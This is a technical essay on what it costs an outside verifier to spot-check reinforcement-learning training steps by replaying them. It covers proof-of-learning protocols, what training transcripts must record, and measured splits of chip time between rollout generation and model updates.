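# What it costs to spot-check reinforcement-learning training steps

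## Spot checks, training transcripts and reinforcement-learning steps

Verifying AI training means trying to establish how a developer produced a model, using evidence that an outsider can test. The developer, whom the literature calls the prover, declares what data and methods it used and for how long. The verifier, who might be a regulator, a treaty inspectorate or a customer, tests the declaration. One way to test it is a spot check, in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen parts of the training run and compares the results with the prover's record of the run, known as the training transcript.

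Researchers designed spot checks for training on fixed datasets. The largest case is pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning adds work to every training step, and a verifier may have to repeat some or all of that work.

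Some of the rules a verifier might enforce could apply specifically to reinforcement learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists the share of steps trained by reinforcement learning among the properties that a verifier could read off a training record. Suppose a rule allows reinforcement learning on maths problems but forbids it on autonomous tasks, where a model works for long stretches with tools, and a developer says it complied. What would a verifier have to re-execute to check this, and what would it cost?

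### The proof-of-learning protocol

Most spot-check designs descend from a protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The protocol was meant for ownership disputes, in which two parties claim the same model. Only the party that trained the model should have its intermediate states from training.

1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights) every *k* steps. It also logs which data points went into each batch, a signature of those data, and settings such as the learning rate.
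2. The prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. After that it cannot quietly substitute another record.
3. The verifier examines the starting point. Random initial weights must pass a statistical test against the distribution that the prover claims to have used, and weights taken from an earlier model need a proof of their own.
4. The verifier chooses segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. (Jia and colleagues choose the segments with the largest weight changes, not a random sample.)
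5. For each segment, the verifier loads the recorded weights *W<sub>t</sub>*, performs the *k* updates with the logged batches and settings, and arrives at its own version of the end weights, *W′<sub>t+k</sub>*. The segment passes if the distance between *W′<sub>t+k</sub>* and the recorded *W<sub>t+k</sub>* is at most a tolerance *δ*.

The tolerance is there because honest replays don't match exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds up a long list of numbers slightly changes the sum, and that order varies between chips and even between runs. These differences accumulate during training. Jia and colleagues measured the error on a small image classifier, relative to the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. The error was about 0.001 of that distance when they replayed single steps, but about 0.96 when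 they replayed the whole run from the same initial weights with the same batches. Using deterministic operations only lowered the whole-run error to 0.57, and it slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

So a verifier can't retrain from the beginning and compare the final weights, even with unlimited computing power. It has to replay the training one segment at a time, restarting each time from a recorded checkpoint. The threshold *δ* must be well above the noise of a short replay and well below the gap between unrelated models. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a plain-language account of the protocol, puts the threshold two orders of magnitude below that gap.

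Newer designs use the same basic method with different details. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the prover compress each epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle root, a single hash that fixes the contents of a set of files, and post it to a ledger. It then selects the segments to check using randomness generated after the posting, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, so the prover cannot prepare only the parts that the verifier will check. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also selects the audited intervals after the commitment, but it compares gradients instead of weights, on the grounds that clipping and scaling can shrink the trace that a deviation leaves in the weights. Both designs replay training on a declared dataset. Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs on tiny models of at most 500,000 parameters, while Su and colleagues worked with post-training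 of existing open models, including the Qwen3 language model.

### From ownership to training rules

Shavit adapted the protocol from ownership disputes to arms control and regulation. In his proposal, firmware on AI chips saves snapshots of the weights in memory at random moments. For each snapshot that an inspector finds, the prover must supply a transcript that accounts for it. The transcript is *T* = {*M*, *D*, *W*}, where *M* holds the settings and random seeds, *D* the ordered training data and *W* the checkpoints. The prover at first hands over only hashes. It later opens the real files inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, where the replay happens.

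Shavit's prover is harder to deal with than a model thief, who wants to fake a training record for less than the cost of training. The prover did the training itself, knows the true transcript, and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run to hide a violation. Guarding against this requires a stronger guarantee, which Shavit calls a Proof-of-Training-Transcript and leaves as an open problem. But Shavit also assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", who cheats only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore doesn't need to check everything, as long as it has a high enough chance of catching a lie.

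A government could not afford to re-execute every training run in full, because it would spend as much on computing as all its AI developers combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They use retraining as the ground truth for only a small subset of segments. They also divide the replay error by how far the weights moved during the segment, so that a segment with little movement doesn't pass merely because all its distances are small.

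The verifier can't replay training that the developer says never happened, so it checks the declaration about autonomous tasks indirectly, by testing whether the declared steps account for the whole path from the initial weights to the final ones. If the developer added undeclared reinforcement learning, then somewhere in the record, replaying a segment with the declared data and settings will not reproduce the next checkpoint.

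Replay checks the computation, however, but doesn't establish where the data came from. When the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI built its reasoning model R1, it collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from a checkpoint that had already gone through reinforcement learning, then used them for ordinary supervised training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A replay of that supervised stage would succeed without revealing the earlier reinforcement learning. The verifier would have to ask where the samples came from and trace them to another transcript.

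### One maths problem, two kinds of step

In pretraining, a competition maths problem might appear on a web page with a worked solution, inside a batch of other text. Every input to the training step, including this batch, exists before the step begins. The step feeds the batch through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each token, and computes the gradient, which is the direction to shift each weight to reduce that error. It then passes the gradient to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

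In reinforcement learning the model gets the problem without the solution. DeepSeek-AI's recipe for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained purely by reinforcement learning, is a well-documented case:

- *Generation.* The current model, or policy, writes 16 separate answers. Each answer is a rollout. It can run to 32,768 tokens (65,536 later in training), and because the software samples each token at random, the 16 differ.
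- *Scoring.* A program compares the final answer in each rollout with the known solution. It also gives credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
- *Comparison within the group.* Each rollout gets an advantage, *A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the 16 rewards.
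- *Update.* Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move far from the policy that wrote the rollouts, and a penalty holds the model near an older reference copy.

If all 16 answers have the right format, 4 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the prover falsely marks one wrong answer as correct, the advantages of all 16 rollouts change, to about +1.48 for those marked correct and −0.67 for the rest. A verifier therefore needs the rewards of the whole group to confirm the weight given to one rollout.

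On an autonomous task, generation would also pause whenever the model issues a command, then continue from the response of an environment such as a code sandbox. A spot check would have to rerun the environment as well.

In this section, a reinforcement-learning step means one full cycle of generating rollouts, running the environments, scoring the results and updating the model. DeepSeek-AI counted every update as a step. It generated 8,192 outputs at a time, split them into 16 mini-batches of 512 and made one update with each, so the 10,400 updates of R1-Zero are about 650 steps as defined here. The cost estimates below use a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, with 8,192 rollouts per step and 16,000 tokens per rollout. That is 131 million generated tokens per step and 131 billion in the run.

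### What the record must hold

The quality of a replay is limited by the quality of the record it uses. The table lists what a verifier would need to repeat each part.

| Part of the step | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Weights and optimizer state | The same, plus the policy that wrote the rollouts and the reference copy |
| Input | Batch order and hashes of the text | Prompts |
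| Generation | None | Rollouts token by token, or the seeds and software needed to regenerate them; temperature and maximum length; the policy version behind each token |
| Environment | None | Code, initial state and every response |
| Scoring | None | Grader code, reference answers and test cases, or reward-model weights; all rewards in the group |
| Update | Loss, learning rate, seeds, numerical settings | The same, plus clipping and penalty settings and the split into mini-batches |
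| End state | Weights | Weights |

Shavit wants the checkpoint to include the optimizer state. Common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, and without them the verifier's first update would differ from the prover's. Su and colleagues also list the numerical configuration, because changing the precision changes the result.

The policy version matters because a rollout can start before a training update and finish after it. In the system that *RollVerify* (2026) describes, generation stops once enough rollouts have finished to fill a training batch, and the system caches the unfinished ones. A rollout that resumes after the update contains tokens from two versions of the model. A verifier who tested the whole rollout against one checkpoint would find a mismatch even if the work was honest.

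Reinforcement learning also weakens one of the verifier's better tools, the prover's advance commitment to its training data. Before pretraining starts, the prover can commit to its data and settings. It can't yet know which weights will result, so it can't tailor the data to support a false account of the training. Shavit notes that this does not obviously extend to online reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance. The prover could still commit to its prompts, graders and seeds beforehand, and then to each batch of rollouts as it appears. Whether this is an adequate substitute depends on how well the verifier can tell that the declared policy generated the recorded rollouts.

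### Operations, chip-hours and utilisation

Costs in this field come in two main units. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks consist of. A chip-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, and it is closer to what a verifier pays for. Utilisation connects them. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves:

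chip time = FLOP / (peak rate × utilisation)

According to Shavit's table of past training runs, GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which would take one Nvidia H100 about 3,640 days at full utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it would take 9,100 days.

For a language model, utilisation depends heavily on whether the tokens are already known. When a model generates text (decode), it must finish each token before it can start the next. When the text already exists, the model can process all its tokens in parallel (prefill). Both take roughly the same arithmetic per token, about 2 FLOP for each parameter that is active for that token, plus an attention term that grows with the length of the text, but they differ greatly in memory traffic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in decode the chip loads the model's large weight matrices to produce a single token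 for each sequence and must then load them again, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Prefill uses each load for many tokens at once.

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates utilisation for a 671-billion-parameter model serving 64 sequences at once on Nvidia H20 chips. Decode there performs about 11 FLOP for every byte it moves, but the chip needs about 74 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even at 80% of the available memory bandwidth, decode uses only 12% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity. An H100 needs about 590 FLOP per byte, so by the same formula the same workload would reach only 1.5% utilisation. Larger batches raise utilisation, and *SPAD* (2025) finds that decode can shift towards being limited by arithmetic when the batch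 is big enough. It also finds that prefill can become limited by memory on very short or very long sequences, so no single ratio converts between decode and prefill.

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, excluding attention, to either write or read a 16,000-token rollout. Although the FLOP counts are equal, writing takes 32 chip-seconds and reading takes 8 on a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, assuming 10% utilisation for decode and 40% for prefill.

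### The baseline

Replaying a pretraining step takes about as much compute as the original step, because the verifier repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update on the same batch. Jia and colleagues say that verifying every step takes as much compute as the training did. Checking a fraction *q* of the steps therefore takes about *q* of the run's FLOP, and about *q* of its chip-hours if the verifier's hardware is as efficient as the prover's. In their protocol, the verifier replays *Q* segments of *k* steps in each epoch of *S* steps, so *q* = *Qk*/*S*. Their image experiments had 390 steps per epoch, so replaying one 12-step segment per epoch would take about 3% of the run's compute.

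The verification overhead is the verifier's computing time divided by that of the run it checks. It excludes the storage of checkpoints, which can take terabytes each, and the time the prover loses saving them. Shavit expected developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

A reinforcement-learning step follows the same rule only if the verifier repeats all of it as efficiently as the prover did. A verifier who regenerates only the 16 answers to one problem may need more than a proportionate share of the hardware time, because decoding a small batch achieves lower utilisation than generating thousands of rollouts together, as the prover does. If the transcript contains the rollouts, the verifier can process them in prefill instead and may need much less time.

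## Where the computing time goes in a reinforcement-learning step

How much more computing it takes to check a reinforcement-learning step than a pretraining step depends largely on how much of the reinforcement-learning step is generation. Papers on training systems tend to say that generation takes up most of the time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 70–80% of training time. Most published measurements of chip time agree, at least roughly, that generation takes the largest share. However, the update performs about three times as many arithmetic operations as generation.

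### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all of its *N* parameters for every token. To generate a token, it multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight, or 2*N* FLOP per token.

Training on a token starts with the same forward pass, which takes another 2*N* FLOP. The backward pass then calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that it can continue into the layer before, and on the layer's weights. Each of these calculations also takes 2*N*, bringing the update to 6*N* per token. If the trainer uses every rollout exactly once, generation accounts for 2/(2 + 6), or 25%, of the FLOP.

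These figures leave out attention, but they are close to a detailed count. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model, on software-engineering tasks. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of weights, called experts, so *N* is the number of active parameters, here 6 billion out of 125 billion. The formula gives 36 billion FLOP per trained token, and Yao and He count about 40 billion with attention included.

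In practice generation's share of the FLOP is often below 25%, because many systems do extra work on the training side:

- To save memory, trainers often throw away the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. This adds about 2*N*. With recomputation, Yao and He's count for the matrix multiplications alone rises to about 50 billion FLOP per token, close to the 48 billion that 8*N* gives.
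- Some systems run each finished rollout through the policy again before the update, to get exact token probabilities (2*N*). Those with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy, as in R1-Zero, also run it through that copy (2*N*). With both passes and no recomputation, generation makes up 2/12 of the FLOP, or 17%.
- A second training pass over the same rollouts adds another 6*N*. The 16 updates that DeepSeek-AI made from each batch of R1-Zero outputs don't count as extra passes, since each update used different rollouts.

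Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, did this accounting for real training runs using GRPO (group relative policy optimization, the method R1-Zero used, which compares rewards within a group). They tried different ways of dividing a fixed FLOP budget. For a 3-billion-parameter model with rule-based rewards, the runs with the highest rewards spent about 72% of the budget on updates. This is close to 75%, but not much should be read into the match, because Wilhelm and Kao trained small adapters on top of frozen weights, which changes the amount of computation in the backward pass, and because they were looking for the best split rather than a typical one.

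### From operations to chip time

Dividing FLOP by the rate at which the chips actually perform them gives chip time. Let *u<sub>g</sub>* be the utilisation during generation and *u<sub>t</sub>* the utilisation during the update. On the same chips, the ratio of the two chip times is

generation time / update time = (2/*u<sub>g</sub>*) / (6/*u<sub>t</sub>*) = *u<sub>t</sub>* / (3*u<sub>g</sub>*)

The size of the model and the peak rate of the chip both cancel. Generation takes longer than the update whenever the update's utilisation is more than three times as high. (If the generator uses 8-bit arithmetic and the trainer 16-bit, as in several of the runs below, both utilisations must refer to the same peak rate.)

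Decoding is slow enough to meet this condition easily. With 100 billion active parameters, generating a 16,000-token rollout takes 32 chip-seconds at 10% utilisation, as calculated earlier. Training on it takes 9.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 24 chip-seconds at 40% utilisation. Generation therefore takes 57% of the chip time but uses 25% of the FLOP. If utilisation during generation is 5%, generation takes 64 chip-seconds, or 73% of the chip time.

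The timings in *MJ* (2026), a paper on training a language model to jailbreak others over several turns, allow a fairly direct check because they list the pass that recomputes token probabilities separately. That pass took 13.3 seconds per step and the update took 43.1 seconds, a ratio of 0.31. This is close to the one third expected from 2*N* and 6*N* when both run at similar utilisation. Generation took 88.4 seconds, more than six times as long as the recomputation pass, for about the same arithmetic per token. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for the other model's replies, so slow decoding may not explain the whole gap.

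### Measured shares when the phases take turns

Most published breakdowns give seconds per step, and how to convert these to chip time depends on how the developer arranged the chips. *Avalon-M1* (2026) distinguishes co-located systems, where generation and training share the same GPUs, from disaggregated systems, where each has its own. In a co-located system where all the GPUs generate and then all of them train, a phase's share of the step time is also its share of the chip time.

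The most useful figures come from papers that don't focus on generation. Besides *MJ*, these include *ARISE* (2026) and *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026), which both time a standard GRPO step as a baseline for a different method. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) and the paper by Cheng and colleagues propose ways to make generation faster or less wasteful, which gave the researchers a reason to study workloads where it is slow. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and adds a measurement of its own. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample.

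In the table, the percentages for *ARISE*, *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* and *MJ* are calculations from the published seconds.

| Source | Set-up | Generation | Rest of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARISE* | Qwen3-4B, 8 A100s | 75% | Update 25%, rewards 1% |
| *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* | Qwen3-8B, 8 H100s, up to 4,096 tokens | 70% | Update 21%, scoring 10% |
| *MJ* | Multi-turn jailbreaking | 59% | Update 29%, token probabilities 9%, other 3% |
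| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 A40s | At least 50% | — |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production inference traces, ordinary and long outputs | 49% and 58% | — |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% | — |
| Cheng and colleagues | Typical training tasks | 70–80% | — |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 32 A100s, responses of up to 8,192–12,288 tokens | About a third | Update just over half, rewards the remainder |

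The 70% figure from Zhang and colleagues is the closest match to the example run's 16,000-token rollouts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it is an upper value and it is unclear which run produced it. The chart they cite in support comes from an 8-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token limit. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for workloads with long outputs, over 90%. They attribute their own lower result to the shorter answers in their data.

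### What moves the split

Output length matters for two reasons, the first of which is memory. While a model generates a rollout, the chip has to keep a cache of intermediate results for every token so far. Longer rollouts need larger caches, so fewer fit in memory at once, and the smaller batches use less of the chip's computing capacity.

The second is stragglers. In a synchronous system, the update can't begin until the last rollout ends, and rollout lengths vary a lot. In one batch of 512 rollouts studied by Zhang and colleagues, 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% approached the length limit. Grouping rollouts of similar length cut idle generation capacity from 74% in their baseline system to under 6%. Cheng and colleagues found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted about half of all GPU time in one run of a 32-billion-parameter model with outputs of up to 20,000 tokens.

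Extra chips don't help much with a straggler, because each token has to wait for the one before. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the GPUs available for generation, training got only 1.2–1.3 times faster. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports runs on eight H100s in which generation time matched the length of the longest rollout divided by its speed, to within a few seconds. Generation took 157 seconds for 16,000 tokens at 102 tokens per second, and 446 seconds at 36 per second. The time other chips spend idle while the longest rollout finishes counts towards the prover's chip-hours, but a verifier doesn't need to reproduce it.

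The number of tokens on each side can also differ. The simple ratio assumes that the trainer processes one token for every token generated. If it processes *r* tokens instead, the ratio becomes

generation time / update time = *u<sub>t</sub>* / (3*r* *u<sub>g</sub>*)

Discarding rollouts lowers *r*. A developer might discard a group because all its rewards are equal, which makes every advantage zero, or might start more rollouts than it needs and drop the slow ones. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, dropped 60% of the rollouts they started this way when they trained the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coding tasks. *r* didn't necessarily fall by as much, since many of those rollouts were unfinished. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) isolates the effect of sampling more rollouts than the trainer uses. On 64 H200s, the sampling method changed the generation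 time, but the update of Qwen3-14B always took about 104–115 seconds because the trainer received the same number of rollouts each time.

Repeated training passes and tool use both raise *r*. When a model reads a file or runs a command, the tool's output becomes part of the rollout, and the trainer has to process it even though the model didn't generate it.

Doubling the number of rollouts per prompt doubles the work of both the generator and the trainer, so group size has little effect on how the time is split between them. It does affect how much of the work is wasted. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, all the rewards agree, making the group useless, in 43% of groups of 8 but only 19% of groups of 16. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a straggler. Larger batches can improve utilisation up to a point. Jiang and colleagues found that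 generation time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts once the batch passed a certain size. Below that size, the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, so additional rollouts add relatively little time.

Decoding with a mixture-of-experts model tends to be less efficient than its FLOP count suggests. Yao and He's model has 512 experts in each layer and sends each token to 10 of them. If 64 sequences decode together, the chip has to load each expert's weights to process only 1.25 tokens on average (64 × 10 / 512). In training, a sequence of 131,072 tokens gives each expert 2,560 tokens on average for the same loading of weights.

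Adding models can shift the balance back towards training or towards rewards. Rule-based rewards take almost no time; in the baseline run of *ARISE* they took 0.4 seconds of a 51-second step. Wilhelm and Kao also tried a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores the steps of the reasoning, and the best share of FLOP for the update fell from 72% to about 44% because the reward model used part of the budget. In *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, the update takes longer than generation. The paper's method uses the same rollouts as the GRPO baseline but runs each one through a teacher model during the update, which increases the update time from 2.3 to 15.2 seconds, or 63% of the step.

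### A run in which the update took longer

Ma and colleagues used no such teacher pass, yet the update still took just over half of each training step. They trained a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to write programs together with machine-checkable proofs. Each attempt lasted up to 20 turns, with a program verifier reporting errors. Each training step took about an hour.

Several of Ma and colleagues' choices would tend to increase the update's share of the step time. They turned off the model's extended reasoning, and on one task the average response shrank during training from about 3,950 tokens to about 1,300. They made one or two training passes over each batch. The trainer also kept the parameters and optimizer state in the host computer's memory and moved them to the GPUs when needed, which saves GPU memory but takes time. They didn't test how much each choice contributed.

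Yao and He's experience suggests that the last one could be enough by itself. They also kept their model's training state in host memory, and their initial trainer processed only about 395 tokens per second on each GPU. At one point the GPUs were at 7–8% utilisation because the system was copying gradients. After a long series of fixes, the trainer reached 4,438 tokens per second. The generating GPUs in their final run each produced about 710 tokens per second, so with the original trainer each token would have taken longer to train on than to generate. A large update share can therefore result from an inefficient trainer as well as from a demanding update.

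### Large runs on separate chips

Larger systems often generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs. The time per step is then a poor measure of how computing time is divided between the two, and the number of GPUs on each side is a better one.

Yao and He's final run used 24 B200 GPUs for generation and 8 for training. A step took 1,344 seconds on average, with the trainer running for 1,013 seconds and waiting for rollouts for the other 331. Generation took 75% of the GPU-seconds, training 19% and the trainer's waiting 6%. Each step generated about 23 million tokens and trained on 36.5 million, including text from tools and some padding, so the ratio *r* was about 1.6. At 2*N* FLOP per generated token and 6*N* per training token, generation accounted for only 17% of the FLOP, not counting the processing of prompts and tool outputs during generation.

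These figures imply that utilisation was 20 times as high in training as in generation. This is partly because decoding is slow, and partly because about a third of the slots for active rollouts were idle at any time while the model waited between turns for a command to finish.

Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis ran four comparable experiments on large open models with coding tasks. The last column of the table below excludes the time the training GPUs spent waiting, but counts the generating GPUs as occupied throughout. Its percentages are calculated from the published GPU counts and waiting times.

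| Run | GPUs generating / training | Trainer waiting | Generation's share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and He, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 / 8 B200 | 25% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-235B, up to 32,000 tokens | 192 / 64 H200 | 30% | 81% |
| Same source, GLM-5, up to 64,000 tokens | 128 / 128 H200 | 74% | 79% |
| Same source, Qwen3-235B, resuming unfinished rollouts | 64 / 32 H200 | 60% | 83% |
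| Same source, Qwen3-235B, up to 128,000 tokens, later stages | 24 / 48 GB300 | 30–60% | 42–56% |

Four of the five runs are at around 80%, even though the GPU split varied from 3:1 to 1:1. The GLM-5 run shows why waiting time must be excluded from the calculation. Its GPUs were split equally, but the training half was idle three quarters of the time. On average, the model succeeded in every attempt on 55% of the problems, so much of what it generated had no training value.

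The last run is an exception, with twice as many GPUs for training as for generation and very long sequences to train on. Training efficiency was low elsewhere too. In the first Qwen3 experiment, the trainer reached only 10.5% utilisation, well below the 40% in the calculation above. Generation could still take four times as much GPU time because its utilisation was even lower.

The largest run with published figures has a similar balance between generation and training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. Its post-training produced over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. The configured capacity reached 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training, so generation had 82% of the GPUs. That is a share of the hardware, and the report doesn't include how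 long each group of GPUs was busy.

Reflection's account also shows that "generation" on long autonomous tasks is a mixture of decode and prefill, because the model receives the growing conversation again at every turn. The system cached over 94% of this input, but through much of the run it still processed more uncached input tokens than it generated. Some of this prefill followed weight updates, after which the system had to recompute the whole context of a rollout in progress. Reflection cautions that the token counts don't directly measure how much computing prefill and decode each require.

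### The example run

The example run's 8,192 rollouts per step, of 16,000 tokens each, are 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, and the trainer uses every rollout once. The chip time divides as follows:

| Part of the step | Share of chip time |
|---|---|
| Generation | 70% |
| Update | 25% |
| Environments and rewards | 5% |

These shares are assumptions. The 70% for generation is the upper value that Zhang and colleagues give for this output length, and it is close to the share in the baseline steps of *ARISE* and *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*. It is higher than the shares in *MJ* and in the measurement by Gholipour and colleagues, about twice the share in the proof-writing run, and about ten percentage points lower than the share in most of the large runs on separate chips. For a frontier developer training on long autonomous tasks, 80% may well be the better guess. But none of the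 measurements comes from a developer of the leading closed models, and a well-funded team might have removed much of the idle time that inflates generation's share in open-source systems.

If generation takes 2.8 times as long as the update, as assumed, then by the formula the update's utilisation must be 8.4 times as high as generation's. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 6 for *MJ*, 9 for *ARISE* and 10 for *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, if each trained once on every generated token, and 20 for Yao and He. If the example run's update reaches 40% utilisation, generation averages 4.8%. That would fit a system that decodes at 10% utilisation and loses about half its generation time to stragglers, much like the run Cheng and colleagues measured.

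The 5% figure for environments and rewards is the least well supported. Rule-based scoring of maths answers can take under 1% of a step, but scoring took 10% in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* and rewards took perhaps 15% in the proof-writing run. In agentic runs, much of this time may not appear as a separate phase, because the generating GPUs wait while commands run elsewhere.

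## The cost of replaying a whole step, compared with pretraining

To replay a full step, the verifier regenerates all 8,192 rollouts, reruns the environments, rescores the rewards and repeats the update. In the example run, reinforcement learning takes about 4 times as much chip time per trained token as pretraining the same model, and about 33 times as much per step. For both kinds of training, replaying 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the run's chip time.

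### Per token, per step and per run

The factor of 4 comes from assuming that the update takes 25% of the step's chip time. Updating on one rollout token takes 6*N* FLOP, the same as pretraining on one token. If both reach the same utilisation, the update takes as much chip time as pretraining on the same tokens, and the whole step takes 1/0.25 = 4 times as much. An RL step contains 131 million tokens, 8.2 times as many as a pretraining step with an assumed batch of 16 million, so it takes 8.2 × 4 ≈ 33 times the chip time.

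The table applies this to the model with 100 billion active parameters, at 40% utilisation in both pretraining and the update, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time per trained token | 1.5 ms | 6 ms | 4 |
| Trained tokens per step | 16 million | 131 million | 8.2 |
| Chip time per step | 6.7 chip-hours | 218 chip-hours | 33 |
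| Cost of replaying 1% of steps | 1% of the run | 1% of the run | 1 |

Replaying a token would take only 1.3 times as many FLOP as in pretraining, and replaying a step 11 times as many, because generation adds 2*N* FLOP per token to the update's 6*N*.

The per-step ratio depends more on batch sizes than on anything specific to reinforcement learning. Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, had a pretraining batch of 67 million tokens, according to *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers. Using that batch size for the pretraining step lowers the ratio from 33 to 8.

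The per-token ratio is more stable but still varies a lot. It is just under 2 for the proof-writing run of Ma and colleagues, where the update took more than half the step, and about 5 for runs that spend 80% of their chip time on generation. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 spent 87% of each step on rollouts, 10% on training and 3% on moving the new weights to the generating chips, which would make the ratio 10. These ratios assume that the update is as efficient as pretraining, and it may not be. In the first Qwen3 run of Chen and colleagues, the trainer reached only 10.5% utilisation. If pretraining that model would reach 40%, the update was 3.8 times slower than pretraining. The whole step took 5.3 times as long as the update, so each trained token took about 20 times as much chip time as in pretraining.

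None of this affects the cost as a share of the run. If a run has *S* steps costing *c* each, replaying a fraction *q* of them costs *qSc*, which is a fraction *q* of the run's total cost, *Sc*. Shavit expected the cost of verification to grow in proportion to the prover's computing, and with full replay it does. The ratios do affect the absolute cost. Replaying 1% of the example run takes about 2,180 chip-hours, while replaying 1% of a pretraining run on the same 131 billion tokens would take 546.

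The rule holds only on average, because some steps take more compute than others. DeepSeek-AI doubled the length limit for R1-Zero's rollouts partway through training, so a sample of mostly late steps could take more than its share of compute to replay. A single step is also 0.1% of the example run, so the verifier has few steps to sample from.

### Why the verifier may pay more than the developer did

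If the verifier works less efficiently than the prover, the overhead is *q* × *m*, where *m* compares the verifier's chip time for a step with the prover's. For the example run,

*m* = 0.70*g* + 0.25*u* + 0.05*e*

where *g*, *u* and *e* are the verifier's chip time for generation, the update, and the environments and rewards, each divided by the prover's. Generation matters most. A verifier that generates half as efficiently as the prover has *m* = 1.70, so a 1% sample costs 1.7% of the run. If only its update is half as efficient, *m* is 1.25.

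The verifier's cluster is one source of inefficiency. Shavit proposed replaying segments on a trusted cluster equipped for small amounts of training, but for a large model the cluster can't be very small. One trillion parameters with their optimizer state take up about 14 TB, which would fill the memory of 175 chips with 80 GB each before any rollout begins. In its benchmark for checkpoint storage, the industry consortium MLCommons treats 1,024 processes (usually one per chip) as a reasonable minimum for training a model of this size. If they ran as efficiently as the prover's chips, 1,024 chips would replay a step of the example run in about 13 minutes. Real steps can take much longer. Based on the figures in *NeMo-DCR*, a Kimi K2 step takes about 3.9 hours before scheduling improvements, so replaying ten such steps one after another would occupy a cluster like the developer's for more than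 a day and a half.

The cluster should also resemble the prover's. Splitting a model across a different number of chips changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Kimi K2's pretraining split the model across groups of 256 GPUs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that replication can depend on both the hardware product and its random behaviour. The verifier can eliminate each source of variation, possibly at significant cost, or model it statistically and allow for it. They think hardware randomness is cheap to control when a model only generates text.

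Generation is especially sensitive to such differences, because one changed token alters everything the model writes after it. Mixture-of-experts models add another way for small errors to grow. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, notes that numerical differences between the generating and training software can send a token to different experts. A verifier with cheaper or older chips may therefore have to run slower software that imitates the prover's arithmetic, and even then it may not get an exact match.

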